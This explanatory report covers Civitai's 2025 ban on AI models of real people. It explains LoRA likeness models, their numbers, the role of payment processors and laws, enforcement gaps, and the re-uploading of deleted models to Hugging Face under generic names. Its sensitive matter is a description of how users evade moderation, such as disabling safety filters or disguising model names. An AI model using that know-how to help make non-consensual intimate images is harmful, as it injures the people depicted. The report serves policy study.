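# Civitai's May 2025 ban on AI models of real people, and what followed

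## What Civitai hosted before the ban

In May 2025 Civitai, the largest website for sharing image-generation models, banned every model and image that depicted a real person. The ban came within days of the signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent. In the same week as the ban, Civitai stopped taking credit cards because it had lost its payment processor, the news site 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

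Justin Maier, a developer in Boise, Idaho, founded Civitai in 2022 as a side project for hobbyists experimenting with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had released for anyone to download. The site opened that November, and by December 2023 it had a staff of 15 and about 10 million visitors a month, according to Sharon Goldman (2023), in *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*. A month earlier, minutes after reporters asked about the deal, the company had confirmed a $5.1 million funding round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn*. In January 2025 Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 231,252 models and more than 40 million images on the site.

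Civitai is a model host, a site where users upload model files for other users to download. Once a file is on someone's own computer, the host cannot control what that person does with it. An image generator such as Midjourney keeps its model on its own servers, so it can refuse a customer's request for an image or close the account. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) treats uploading by outsiders as the defining feature of model hosts and groups Civitai with Hugging Face, a much more general host that research laboratories also use.

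Civitai also ran its own generator, where users paid with Buzz, an internal currency they could buy with real money. They could also spend Buzz on bounties, which were paid requests for other users to make a model or image. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) identifies the bounty system as the feature that set Civitai apart from rival image sites. When bounties were introduced in November 2023, many of the requests were for models of celebrities and social media influencers, nearly all of them women. At least one was for a private person with no significant public presence online, according to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*.

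### How a LoRA works

Of the models that Wagner and Cetinic counted, 9,948 were base models, which can generate images on their own. The other 221,304 were adapters, add-on files that work only when loaded alongside a base model. The most important kind here is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a new person, style or subject to what a base model can generate.

A base model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. The obvious way to teach it a new face is to adjust all of those numbers and save a second copy of the whole model, which takes a lot of computing power and produces a very large file. Low-rank adaptation, which researchers devised in 2021 for language models, avoids this. It leaves each original matrix W frozen and learns a correction to it, in the form of two thin matrices, B and A. The model then works with

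W + BA

in place of W. If W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, B might have 1,024 rows and only 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 1,024 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a full 1,024 by 1,024 grid, the right shape to add to W. The shared dimension, 16 in this case, is the rank, and whoever trains the LoRA chooses it.

W contains 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. B and A contain 16,384 each, or 32,768 together, which is about 3% as many. At two bytes per number, B and A take up 64 kilobytes instead of the 2 megabytes needed for W, and the LoRA saves the same amount on every matrix of that size that it modifies. A rank-16 correction can change W in only a limited number of independent ways, but this hardly matters for a face, because the base model can already draw people in general and the LoRA has to add only what distinguishes one person from the rest.

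Training so few numbers takes little computing power. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) judged that a consumer computer could do the work, and they found many uploaders who said they had used a few dozen photographs or fewer. Copying a LoRA is even easier, because it is an ordinary file. A copy on another site works as well as the original with any compatible base model.

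Users can also combine LoRAs on the same base model, such as one for a face and another for a pose or style, even if different people made them. Civitai's rules did not account for these combinations.

### The rule on real people and its gap

Before 2025, Civitai's policy on real people mostly covered images. It prohibited "portraying people in any mature or suggestive context", as quoted by Hawkins and colleagues, and let people ask the site to remove their likeness. It allowed likeness models, which are model files made to generate images of one identifiable real person, as long as the sample images on the model's page were not sexual. A user could download a likeness model, combine it with a sexual model at home, and produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Hawkins and colleagues call this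 a loophole that went against the policy's intent but not its wording.

In 2023, 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* reported that users could combine Civitai's models of specific people with any of the pornographic models on the site. Its reporters had seen the resulting images on Civitai itself, on its Discord chat server and elsewhere, so users were also breaking the rule against sexual pictures. Hany Farid, an image forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told them that the threat had spread from people with a large digital footprint to people with "even a modest digital footprint".

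Civitai tightened its controls that December after a further investigation, as 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes. OctoML, which ran Civitai's on-site generator, had concluded internally that some of the output "could be categorized as child pornography". Civitai responded with an automatic safeguard meant to keep children out of sexual images and a filter meant to reject prompts that paired celebrities' names with sexual terms. In the reporters' tests, the filter blocked prompts about some celebrities but not others. OctoML ended the relationship anyway, and within days Civitai said it had found a possible replacement. The measures applied only to images made on Civitai's own generator, so they did not affect the use of likeness models that people had already downloaded.

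Maier defended open hosting on principle. Goldman reports that he cited the New Testament parable in which servants must let the weeds grow among the wheat, because pulling up the weeds would uproot the wheat too. He also argued that hobbyists working on sexual images had improved how models draw bodies in general, including hands and faces. That may be a reason to host pornographic models, but it is much harder to see why better anatomy would require thousands of files that each reproduce one named person.

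He also told Goldman that only a very small group of people made objectionable content, and the company said that under 20% of posted content was "PG-13 or above". But Wagner and Cetinic found that images rated not safe for work rose from 41% of the total in January 2023 to 80% by the end of 2024, and they cite an earlier study that put the share at 56% in October 2023, two months before the interview. The company and the researchers may have used different thresholds, and automatic classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men, but the gap looks too wide for definitions alone to explain.

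Civitai banned photorealistic depictions of minors outright, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site designed to produce them, which is some evidence that Civitai could enforce a rule on the model files themselves. Adults depicted by a model, however, had to discover it and then appeal for its removal. Wagner and Cetinic point out that by then other users had probably downloaded the model many times and might have passed it on.

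### How many likeness models there were

Two studies measured how many likeness models Civitai hosted shortly before the ban, using the metadata Civitai published for each file. Hawkins and colleagues collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439, with 14,908,183 downloads since November 2022. Four in five were LoRAs. Uploads were still accelerating when the data ended, with almost 2,400 added in December 2024 alone. The study dates a marked jump to August 2024, when the company Black Forest Labs released Flux, a newer and better open base model.

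The term "celebrity" was used loosely. More than 1,000 of the models had tags suggesting that the person depicted was known from Instagram, and one of those people had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Downloads were also spread across many models. The 100 most popular, 97 of which depicted women, accounted for roughly a tenth of all downloads, and the remaining 34,000 or so accounted for some 13 million.

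Supply was more concentrated, though not extremely so. The models came from 2,804 accounts, about half of which had uploaded only one. A single user had uploaded 975, nearly 3% of the total. Tips seem unlikely to have motivated many of the uploads, since users tipped only about $1,500 worth of Buzz across all these models, not counting bounties.

The same team assembled a second sample of 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names, leaving out those that few people used. They read the models' names and descriptions and labelled by hand each one intended to depict an identifiable person.

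| Base model family | Likeness models on Civitai | Likeness models on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 799 of 7,119 (11%) | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) |
| Flux | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) | 186 of 1,286 (14%) |

About 96% of these roughly 2,080 likeness models depicted women. That percentage comes from the hand-labelled sample, but the tags on the larger set of 34,439 "Celebrity" models lean the same way, with 6,883 models marked "female" and 99 marked "male". The comparison between the two hosts is rougher because the team kept only LoRAs from Civitai and applied a different popularity threshold to each site, and because Hugging Face discloses only monthly downloads while Civitai gives lifetime totals. Still, the difference is large enough that Civitai was clearly the main host of the two.

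Wagner and Cetinic counted models of real people using Civitai's own "person of interest" flag, which they found on 33,804 adapters, or 15.27% of all the adapters on the site. To estimate how many people these depicted, they converted disguised names in the filenames back to ordinary spelling, used language software to pick out personal names, and asked a large language model, DeepSeek, for each person's likely profession and country. After they excluded fictional characters, group models and uncertain cases, and counted each person only once, 16,078 individuals remained. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men.

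A language model guessed the professions and countries, and Wagner and Cetinic acknowledge that it may have misclassified people. The count of individuals is also approximate because it depends on software recognising names correctly. The count of adapters is more reliable because it comes directly from Civitai's flag. The 2026 journal version in *Big Data & Society* again reports "a significant number of models intended to mimic real individuals".

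Two different markers, an uploader's tag and a flag in the site's records, both gave a figure near 34,000. This agreement is reassuring, but less so than agreement between two independent surveys would be, because both teams relied on Civitai's own data. Both would have missed any likeness model with neither marker, as well as anything people made privately and never uploaded. The number of likeness models on the site also kept growing after the counts. Civitai removed at least 50,000 of them after it changed its policy, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Five more months at the December 2024 rate would have brought the total to about 46,000, so growth alone could explain most of the difference between 34,000 and 50,000.

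The larger unknown is what people made with the models they downloaded. Nearly 15 million downloads does not mean 15 million people, and the total does not show how many images they made. A downloaded model may never be used, or it may produce thousands of images that only their maker sees. Hawkins and colleagues chose on ethical grounds not to generate images with the models, so they could not test how realistic or sexual the output was.

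The tags are weak evidence of a model's purpose because the old rule gave uploaders good reason to hide a sexual one. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% were tagged "sexy", but only 77 were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw". A few uploaders were open about a sexual purpose anyway, including one who wrote that a model of an adult performer was trained on explicit images and tended to produce more of them. The most direct evidence that people used Civitai's likeness models to make NCII is still what 404 Media's reporters saw in 2023. It shows that the practice existed, but it can't be used to estimate what share of downloads were for that purpose.

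## What Civitai changed, and whether law or payment companies forced it

In January 2025, Civitai's payment processors told it to remove all sexual material or lose the ability to take payments, as the company told its users that October (Civitai, 2025). Civitai kept sexual material but narrowed what it allowed. In April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people, and fetishes involving bodily excretions, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also made models and images of real people harder to find and stopped users from earning money with them. Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), a later account of its moderation, says the company added the April bans "to meet the needs of payment processors".

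These concessions did not save its card service. On 20 May, the day after President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, Civitai announced that its processor would stop serving it on Friday the 23rd. In Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), the company urged users to buy Buzz or an annual membership while they still could, and told them to expect card payments again the following month. The processor left on 22 May, a day early and without warning, and Civitai posted the ban on real people the same day. (404 Media dated the card notice a day earlier and the ban a day later than Civitai's own posts do.)

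Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) banned any model or image "based on a real human being", whether that person was a celebrity, an influencer or a private individual. The ban also covered non-sexual content, including PG-rated portraits and fan art of film characters that showed the actor, such as Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Uploaders kept access to their own files for "a short period of time" before Civitai deleted them.

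### How Civitai and 404 Media explained the ban

Civitai gave a commercial reason and a legal one. The commercial reason was more specific: removing real people was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", and Civitai had to finish that week. For the legal reason, Civitai described "an increasingly strict regulatory landscape" in several countries and cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the European Union's AI Act. It told users that it had to comply to remain accessible to the wider public and keep offering creators ways to earn money.

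404 Media gave more weight to outside pressure. Its article *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) noted the laws Civitai had cited but described the ban as one of a series of changes made under "increased pressure from payment processing service providers and 404 Media's reporting". A later 404 Media article gave pressure from payment processors as the only cause.

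Everyone therefore agrees that payment companies played a part. How much the law contributed depends on what the two statutes required of a site like Civitai in May 2025.

### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly use an online service to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A separate criminal clause covers a "digital forgery", meaning an intimate image made with AI or other software that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic image of the individual. The definition excludes obviously artificial pictures, such as cartoons. The Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent.

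For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person did not consent to its publication and had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting. They must also show that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the publisher intended or caused harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For a forgery of a minor, prosecutors must instead show that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse someone sexually, and the maximum is three years. Threatening to publish a forgery to intimidate or extort someone is also a crime.

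These criminal provisions took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to prepare for their own obligations (National Law Review, 2026). Since 19 May 2026, a "covered platform" has had to give people a way to report an intimate image published without their consent. A valid request must be signed, identify the image, and include a short statement of the person's good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements. This part of the law penalises a platform for mishandling requests. A user posting such an image is not enough on its own to make the platform liable under it, although Maiberg described the Act as holding platforms liable for nonconsensual AI-generated adult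 content.

Civitai almost certainly counts as a covered platform, because the definition includes public websites that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, such as images. The duty therefore applies to the pictures in its galleries and on its model pages, but it does not obviously apply to the models themselves. A LoRA shows nobody until someone uses it to generate a picture, so uploading one with innocuous sample images does not publish an intimate image of anyone. The person it was trained to depict also cannot use the 48-hour procedure to have it deleted, because the procedure covers only images.

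A prosecutor might still argue that a LoRA is itself a visual depiction. The Act takes its definition of an intimate visual depiction from a 2022 law, which in turn relies on a child pornography statute that counts stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image" as a visual depiction. But those words fit a compressed photograph much better than a LoRA, which contains no finished picture and helps produce a different one for every prompt.

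Complying with the Act would have required much less than Civitai did. The site already prohibited sexual images of real people. It needed only a request form and enough staff to act on requests within 48 hours, and it had a year to arrange both.

### Enforcement in 2026

The FTC can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). A week before the duty took effect, the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies to remind them of it. The recipients listed in Fox LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026) are large general platforms and app companies, including Meta, Reddit, Discord and X, and none of them mainly hosts image models.

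On 20 May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. FTC staff wrote in the template for these letters that they had reason to believe the recipient was a covered platform that had failed to comply. That is a fairly broad reading of "covered platform", because these sites mainly sell a tool, and the agency might extend it to model hosts that have no image galleries. But doing so would make little difference to likeness models, because the letters are based on the same duty to remove images on request. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a consumer alert from September, asks people to report platforms that have missed the 48-hour deadline.

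Minnesota has tried to regulate the tools directly with a law prohibiting nudification technology. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudify apps but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. If the court agrees, American legislators will find it hard to write a law that covers model files, and decisions about those files will stay largely with hosts and the companies they depend on.

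### The European rules

Under the AI Act, the other law that Civitai cited, anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deepfake (a realistic synthetic image or video of an identifiable person) must disclose that it is artificial. In May 2025 this duty was still more than a year from taking effect. It applies to whoever makes the deepfake, not the site that supplied the model, and it does not require the deepfake to be taken down, so Civitai did not have to delete any files to comply.

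The EU has since gone further by amending the AI Act to ban AI "nudification" systems from 2 December 2026. The ban most clearly covers public generators built for that purpose. It probably does not cover a LoRA on its own, because the Act distinguishes models from AI systems, and a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Civitai acted eighteen months before the ban took effect, so the ban does not explain its decision.

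### Why payment pressure explains more than the law

The timing suggests that payment companies, rather than the law, forced the changes. Civitai restricted likeness models in April, before the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, and it attributes the new categories it introduced that month to payment processors. Its prospective payment partners set the deadline for removals in the week of 22 May, when no statute required Civitai to remove anything.

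The two laws also don't easily explain the scope of the ban, since neither required a host to remove PG portraits or pictures of Indiana Jones. Civitai may have chosen a simple rule that went well beyond its legal duties out of caution, but it had narrower options, at least for foreign laws. When it decided it could not afford to comply with Britain's Online Safety Act, it blocked UK visitors and left the site unchanged for everyone else.

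It is also unclear why pressure from payment companies would lead Civitai to remove fully clothed depictions of actors. Civitai blamed the loss of its processor on its decision to allow mature content, its term for material rated R, X or XXX, and the January ultimatum had also concerned sexual material. But that processor was already due to leave when Civitai posted the ban. Civitai probably intended the ban to satisfy different companies, the "specialist" processors that take on clients others consider too risky. Such companies might tolerate pornography but not pornography of people who never agreed to it. If so, Civitai banned models of real people in the hope of keeping mature content.

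This is an inference, because Civitai did not name the partners or publish their terms. They may have demanded the removal of PG content, or asked for something narrower and left Civitai to choose a rule that was easier to apply. Another model host, Tensor.Art, restricted both pornographic and celebrity content in July 2025, which gives the inference some support. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) reported that Tensor.Art had acted under pressure from payment processors, and quoted its announcement, which cited "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations". But the two cases are not independent, because Tensor.Art also blamed its restrictions on the controversy over models of real people on Civitai, which had affected it through a feature for importing Civitai models.

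The law may have had an indirect effect. A payment company that saw Congress criminalise publishing synthetic NCII would have had good reason to avoid a site known for supplying the tools to make it, even if the site itself was not breaking the law. Press coverage could also have put payment companies off. In 2023 Civitai added filters on the day 404 Media published an investigation, and its supplier OctoML then left. But no processor has publicly explained its decision, so the influence of the Act and of 404 Media's reporting on the events of May 2025 is plausible but undocumented.

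### Whether card payments came back

Card payments returned in October 2025, four months later than Civitai had promised, and only for users willing to forgo mature content. In August the company had launched Civitai Green, a filtered view of the site without sexual content. On 13 October it made Green a separate service with its own version of Buzz, which users could buy by card through the processor Stripe. The main site still did not accept cards. The number of people buying Buzz had fallen from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September.

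Civitai gave two explanations for the Stripe deal. In October it complained that even high-risk processors had strict requirements, and wrote that it was building around the system "instead of begging for permission". In November it credited its moderation, which it said had reassured compliance partners. Better moderation may have helped, but Stripe agreed to serve a site without mature content, which is close to what processors had demanded in January.

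By autumn 2026, Civitai had moved its safe-for-work service to its main address and mature content to a second site. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's changelog, mentions blocked mature content on the main site and, in October, members who pay by card. According to Sogni's *Civitai alternative*, the second site has accepted only cryptocurrency since the two separated in April 2026, but this is a competitor's marketing page and therefore weak evidence.

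The ban on models of real people did not restore card payments for the site as it was in May 2025. Civitai kept the ban anyway. In November 2025, when its main site had no card service to lose, it still listed the detection of celebrities and other real people among its safeguards. It may have hoped for a later payment deal, but by then it may also have had legal or reputational reasons to keep the models off the site.

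### The objection that the ban was too broad

Users were already objecting to the April rules. When Civitai lost its card processor despite those rules, some asked why it did not reverse them, and it replied that this would "immediately close the door to future credit card options". The May ban gave users a stronger complaint because it removed a great deal of lawful and harmless work. Fan art of a film character is not NCII, and a PG picture of a politician may be satire. Civitai acknowledged that the ban would frustrate many people and said it had often defended "the value of likeness content".

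The breadth of the rule is easy to defend for model files. The old rule failed because a host cannot tell from a model's sample images what someone will make after downloading it. To be sure it is not supplying a tool for making NCII of a particular person, a host has to withhold the file or get that person's agreement. This argument does not apply to finished images. A PG picture of an actor gives a malicious user almost nothing that ordinary photographs would not, and Civitai could have kept such pictures while deleting the models.

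The complaint is also about who made the decision. 404 Media called payment processors the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily make available online, and Civitai wrote in October that it wanted to ensure no payment company or government could shut down creative AI. This complaint predates AI image generators. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non Consensual Porn* describes how Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments to Pornhub in 2020, and how the American Civil Liberties Union asked the FTC to investigate Mastercard for discriminating against sex workers.

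One reply is that a payment company may choose its customers, and that its choice here protected people whom the law had left without a remedy. Anyone depicted by a likeness model had good reason to welcome the result. But the April rules show why processors are bad at protecting consent. They were trying to limit their own risk, which only sometimes coincides with protecting the people depicted. The pressure that made likeness models harder to find also led Civitai to ban content involving hypnosis and diaper fetishes, which need not depict any real person.

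A consent check would answer much of the objection, because it would let willing people share models of themselves. Civitai wrote in the ban announcement that it was working with industry partners on "consent-verification standards", which might allow it to bring back likeness models that met them. In October 2026, its release notes described a much weaker safeguard for people training models on MiniMax H3, a video and image generator. Before such a model first goes public, its creator must confirm that they had the right to train and share it. This safeguard relies on the uploader's word, as the old system did, and doesn't require anyone to ask the person depicted.

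## The case that the ban cut off a main supply of deepfake tools

The argument that the ban mattered starts with Civitai's large share of the public supply. Hawkins and colleagues labelled reasonably popular Stable Diffusion and Flux models by hand and found 1,884 likeness models on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face. The proportion of likeness models on Civitai was also rising. They made up 44% of the sample's Flux LoRAs from December 2024, compared with 35% of all those added since Flux came out that August.

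Civitai's lead over Hugging Face looks smaller when measured by downloads. By the end of 2024, the sample's Flux likeness models had been downloaded 721,705 times from Civitai in about five months, or roughly 144,000 times a month. Those on Hugging Face were downloaded 75,632 times in one month, about half the Civitai rate. But the sample left out most of Civitai's likeness models. All 34,439 that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" averaged about 570,000 downloads a month from the site's launch to the end of 2024, more than seven times the monthly figure for all the likeness models in the Hugging Face sample combined. This comparison probably overstates Civitai's lead, because the Hugging Face search covered only models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names. Civitai was still clearly the largest public source, but Hugging Face was a more serious second source than the number of files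 suggests.

Having so many models on one searchable site also made them easy to recommend. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, describes watching members of online groups devoted to NCII repeatedly explain how easily they could make pornography of YouTubers, Twitch streamers or barely known Instagram users, and link to the models on Civitai. Those links stopped working once Civitai deleted the models. An experienced user could train a replacement, but a newcomer who had relied on the links would have had to learn how or look elsewhere.

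Small obstacles like this may prevent a good deal of misuse. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues this partly from the history of two image generators released in 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, filtered sexual images out of the training data and blocked prompts containing celebrities' names. Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion, with a safety filter that users could easily switch off. People found ways around some of OpenAI's safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone successfully used DALL-E 2 to make NCII of particular people at scale. Modified versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making it.

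The comparison only partly supports the ban. OpenAI never gave up control of DALL-E 2, whereas people had already downloaded Civitai's likeness models nearly 15 million times. The ban still made it harder for people to get a model they did not already have, such as one of a person who had only recently become known.

### How many models Civitai deleted

The best evidence that Civitai carried out the ban comes from outside the company. Wagner and Cetinic, who had been collecting data from the site, counted at least 50,000 likeness models that it deleted after the policy changed. They gave 404 Media a spreadsheet listing each model's name, its former address on Civitai and its hash, a string of characters that identifies the exact file. Almost all the names belonged to female celebrities or lesser-known internet personalities.

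That is about 16,000 more than either research team had counted around the turn of the year. Uploads at the December rate would account for about 12,000 of the difference. The true number could be higher, because uploads had been accelerating, or lower, because in April Civitai made likeness models harder to find and stopped people from earning money with them, which may have discouraged uploaders.

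The counts also used different definitions. The list of deletions may include base models, which Wagner and Cetinic's earlier figure left out, or likeness models that had neither the "Celebrity" tag nor the "person of interest" flag until Civitai searched for them. Either could account for the remaining 4,000 or so without any of the earlier counts being badly wrong.

The 50,000 deletions were far more than a token effort. They exceed the number of likeness models that either team had found on the site a few months earlier, though a list of deleted models cannot show how many Civitai missed.

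### First reactions

The Oxford Internet Institute, where Hawkins and colleagues did their study, welcomed the ban in a note added on 27 May 2025 to its press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). The institute expected Civitai to remove all of the roughly 35,000 models in the study and said this would help protect the privacy and rights of the people depicted. The note described what Civitai had promised only days before, so it is little evidence of the ban's results.

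The study also gives figures for a ban that Civitai was already enforcing. The company had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and removing five to ten such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues took this as a sign that removal can work when a host looks for prohibited models itself instead of waiting for complaints.

People who made NCII noticed the change at once. In a Telegram channel that Maiberg was following, several users urged others to save as many likeness models as they could, and some complained that the models had already gone. Maiberg searched Civitai and also found that models had gone. One person who had made a great deal of NCII wrote, "The removal of those models really affect me". This evidence comes from one channel in the first few days, but it is useful because the complaint came from the kind of user the ban was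 supposed to hinder.

Some users had begun archiving models earlier in May, when Civitai first said that payment companies were pressing it to change its rules. By the time of the ban, their Discord server had more than 100 members. Civitai had promised uploaders a short period of access to their own files, but it made many models inaccessible to everyone else sooner than the archivists had expected. One archivist said there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up".

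The ban removed thousands of models from Civitai, but the original uploaders and anyone who had already downloaded the models could keep their files. Maiberg expected the ban to hamper the makers of NCII only for a short time, because uploaders could take their models to other sites. The archivists later copied some of the deleted models to Hugging Face.

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Florida, reached a more hopeful conclusion. It cites Civitai's policy as proof that a host can take effective action and that the impact can be measured. It contrasts the policy with the law, since many members of the forums studied knew about the relevant laws and were unconcerned by them. The deletion count strongly supports the claim that a host can act effectively. The impact on how much NCII people make is harder to establish, and the study's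 forum posts cannot settle it because they begin in June 2025, after the ban.

### Weak enforcement on Civitai

The most serious objection to this optimistic view is that Civitai has often failed to enforce its own rules. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer examined 4,847 bounties that users posted between October 2023 and the end of January 2025. They used a language model to find possible requests for deepfakes, then checked each result by hand. Of the 323 requests they confirmed, 290 targeted women, 32 targeted men and one targeted a non-binary person.

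Civitai's rules at the time allowed 299 of these requests because they were not sexual. The other 24 were sexual and broke the rules. On some bounties for real people, Civitai displayed a notice that it permitted only work-safe images and non-commercial use, with a way for the person depicted to request removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the non-sexual requests but only 58.3% of the sexual ones (14 of 24). This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain because there were so few sexual requests.

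There were probably more than 24 sexual requests. The language model refused to process the most explicit pictures, so for bounties with mature images the researchers gave it only the titles and descriptions. It would have missed any of these that identified the target only in a photograph. The 24 it found were recognisable from their text alone, which suggests that Civitai could have caught them with a fairly simple check.

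Civitai could also have focused on a small number of accounts. The most active fifth of people requesting deepfakes posted about 56% of the requests, and Hawkins and colleagues had suggested banning the most prolific uploaders of likeness models.

All of these figures describe how Civitai enforced its earlier, weaker policy. There is much less evidence from after the ban. Ghosh and colleagues say that both sexual and non-sexual deepfakes still appeared to be on the site when they wrote, around January 2026, but they give no count. *MIT Technology Review* checked the site that month and found that old requests for deepfakes were still live and winning files were still for sale.

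This was a clear failure, and it is hard to excuse. Civitai had eight months to remove the material, and the researchers found only 323 requests, which one person could have read in a few days. Civitai may have deleted ordinary model pages and overlooked files that users had submitted as bounty entries, but it has not explained why those files remained.

The failure is nevertheless small compared with 50,000 deletions. The leftover bounties show that Civitai's removal was incomplete, which matters a great deal to the women whose likenesses were still on sale, but they do not show that the site had again become a general library of likeness models. Testing that would require repeating one of the earlier counts with the same method and comparing new uploads with those from before May 2025.

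### Why models of unknown people are hard to detect

Even with better enforcement, automated systems that can look for celebrities would not be able to detect a model of someone who is not well known. Maiberg raised this problem when Civitai announced the ban.

A host can detect AI models of celebrities by comparing each model's name and tags with a list of famous people, or by comparing the faces in its sample images with published photographs. Uploaders can disguise a name by replacing letters with numbers, but Wagner and Cetinic reversed many of these disguises with software, and a host could do the same.

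None of this works for a private person with no public record, because the host has no list containing that person's name and no photograph to compare with the sample images. An uploader can also invent a name and describe the subject as fictional. Many people legitimately train LoRAs to draw an invented character consistently, and the sample images from such a model can look exactly like those from a model of a real neighbour or classmate. Opening the file does not help, since it contains only numbers, and running it produces more pictures of a face the host cannot identify.

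The research has the same limitation. Wagner and Cetinic excluded anyone their language model could not identify, so their total of 16,078 individuals is a poor measure of how many private people Civitai's models depicted. Maiberg reports that the site hosted some models of private people.

Claims of consent are also difficult to check. Ghosh and colleagues found three bounties whose posters said they were asking for models or images of themselves. In a fourth, other users questioned the ethics of the request, and the poster replied that the person pictured was his wife. Civitai had no procedure for her to confirm this.

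The ban therefore protects famous people better than private ones. A private person usually has to learn that a model exists and report it, much as under the old rules. The new policy gives uploaders a reason not to advertise a model under a real person's name, which should make the model harder for strangers to find. But a former partner or classmate who already knows what the file contains doesn't need to search for it.

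### What Civitai still hosted

Civitai remained a major source of models for generating sexual images after the ban. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image-generation models that openly advertised harmful services. They found 23,947, of which 10,678 were on Civitai as of 31 May 2026, more than on any other site.

That number is weak evidence that the ban failed, because few of these models depicted real people. Wang and colleagues counted a service as harmful if any of seven hosts prohibited or restricted it. About three-quarters of the models on the eight sites were for sexual or nude images, many of which Civitai allows, and more than a third involved intellectual property infringement (a model could fall into several categories). Only 935, about 4%, offered likenesses of real people. Even if all of them had been on Civitai, they would have amounted to less than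 2% of the number it had deleted.

The true number of likeness models is almost certainly higher than 935. Wang and colleagues searched for 99 keywords, only about ten for each category of harm, and then had a language model read the descriptions of the candidates. This method could easily miss a file labelled only with a person's name or a meaningless title. However, they also counted each version of a model and each copy on another site separately, which inflates the total. The study is reasonable evidence that openly advertised likeness models had become uncommon, but it does not show how many people were hiding such models.

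The sexual models that Civitai kept may still contribute to NCII. In autumn 2025, Kamachee and colleagues searched for sexual versions of video generators that anyone can download. They describe Civitai as by far the most prominent distributor of sexual models, but the studies they cite for this used data from before the ban. Alibaba's Wan 2.x family of generators accounted for 62% of the search results for sexual video models on Civitai and an archive of its content, and for 94% of the results for sexual videos on Civitai itself.

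Kamachee and colleagues could not measure NCII directly, so they used sexual content in general as a proxy. The proxy is particularly weak for Civitai after May 2025. The ban left models for making other sexual content in place, so the amount of sexual content could stay much the same even if the policy worked perfectly.

But their paper also points to a gap in that policy. Some video generators can animate a still photograph, and some image tools can replace the clothed parts of a picture with a nude body. Someone using these methods can use an ordinary photograph of the victim instead of a likeness model. In January 2025, one of the 30 most downloaded adapters on Civitai had a name that referred to nudification, according to Wagner and Cetinic. A model like that is not based on any particular person, so a ban on models of real people does not cover it.

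## The case that the ban only moved the models

In July 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted likeness models on Hugging Face. The archivists who had begun saving Civitai's models in May had uploaded them. Their Discord server had grown to hundreds of members, who were still finding and uploading more models.

### The copies on Hugging Face

The re-uploads had generic names such as "LORA" or "Test model", and their pages did not show whom they depicted, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have found them. The archivists kept a separate index that linked each model's old identity on Civitai to its new address. 404 Media's reporter had Wagner and Cetinic's spreadsheet of at least 50,000 deleted models and found the copies by looking up its entries in this index.

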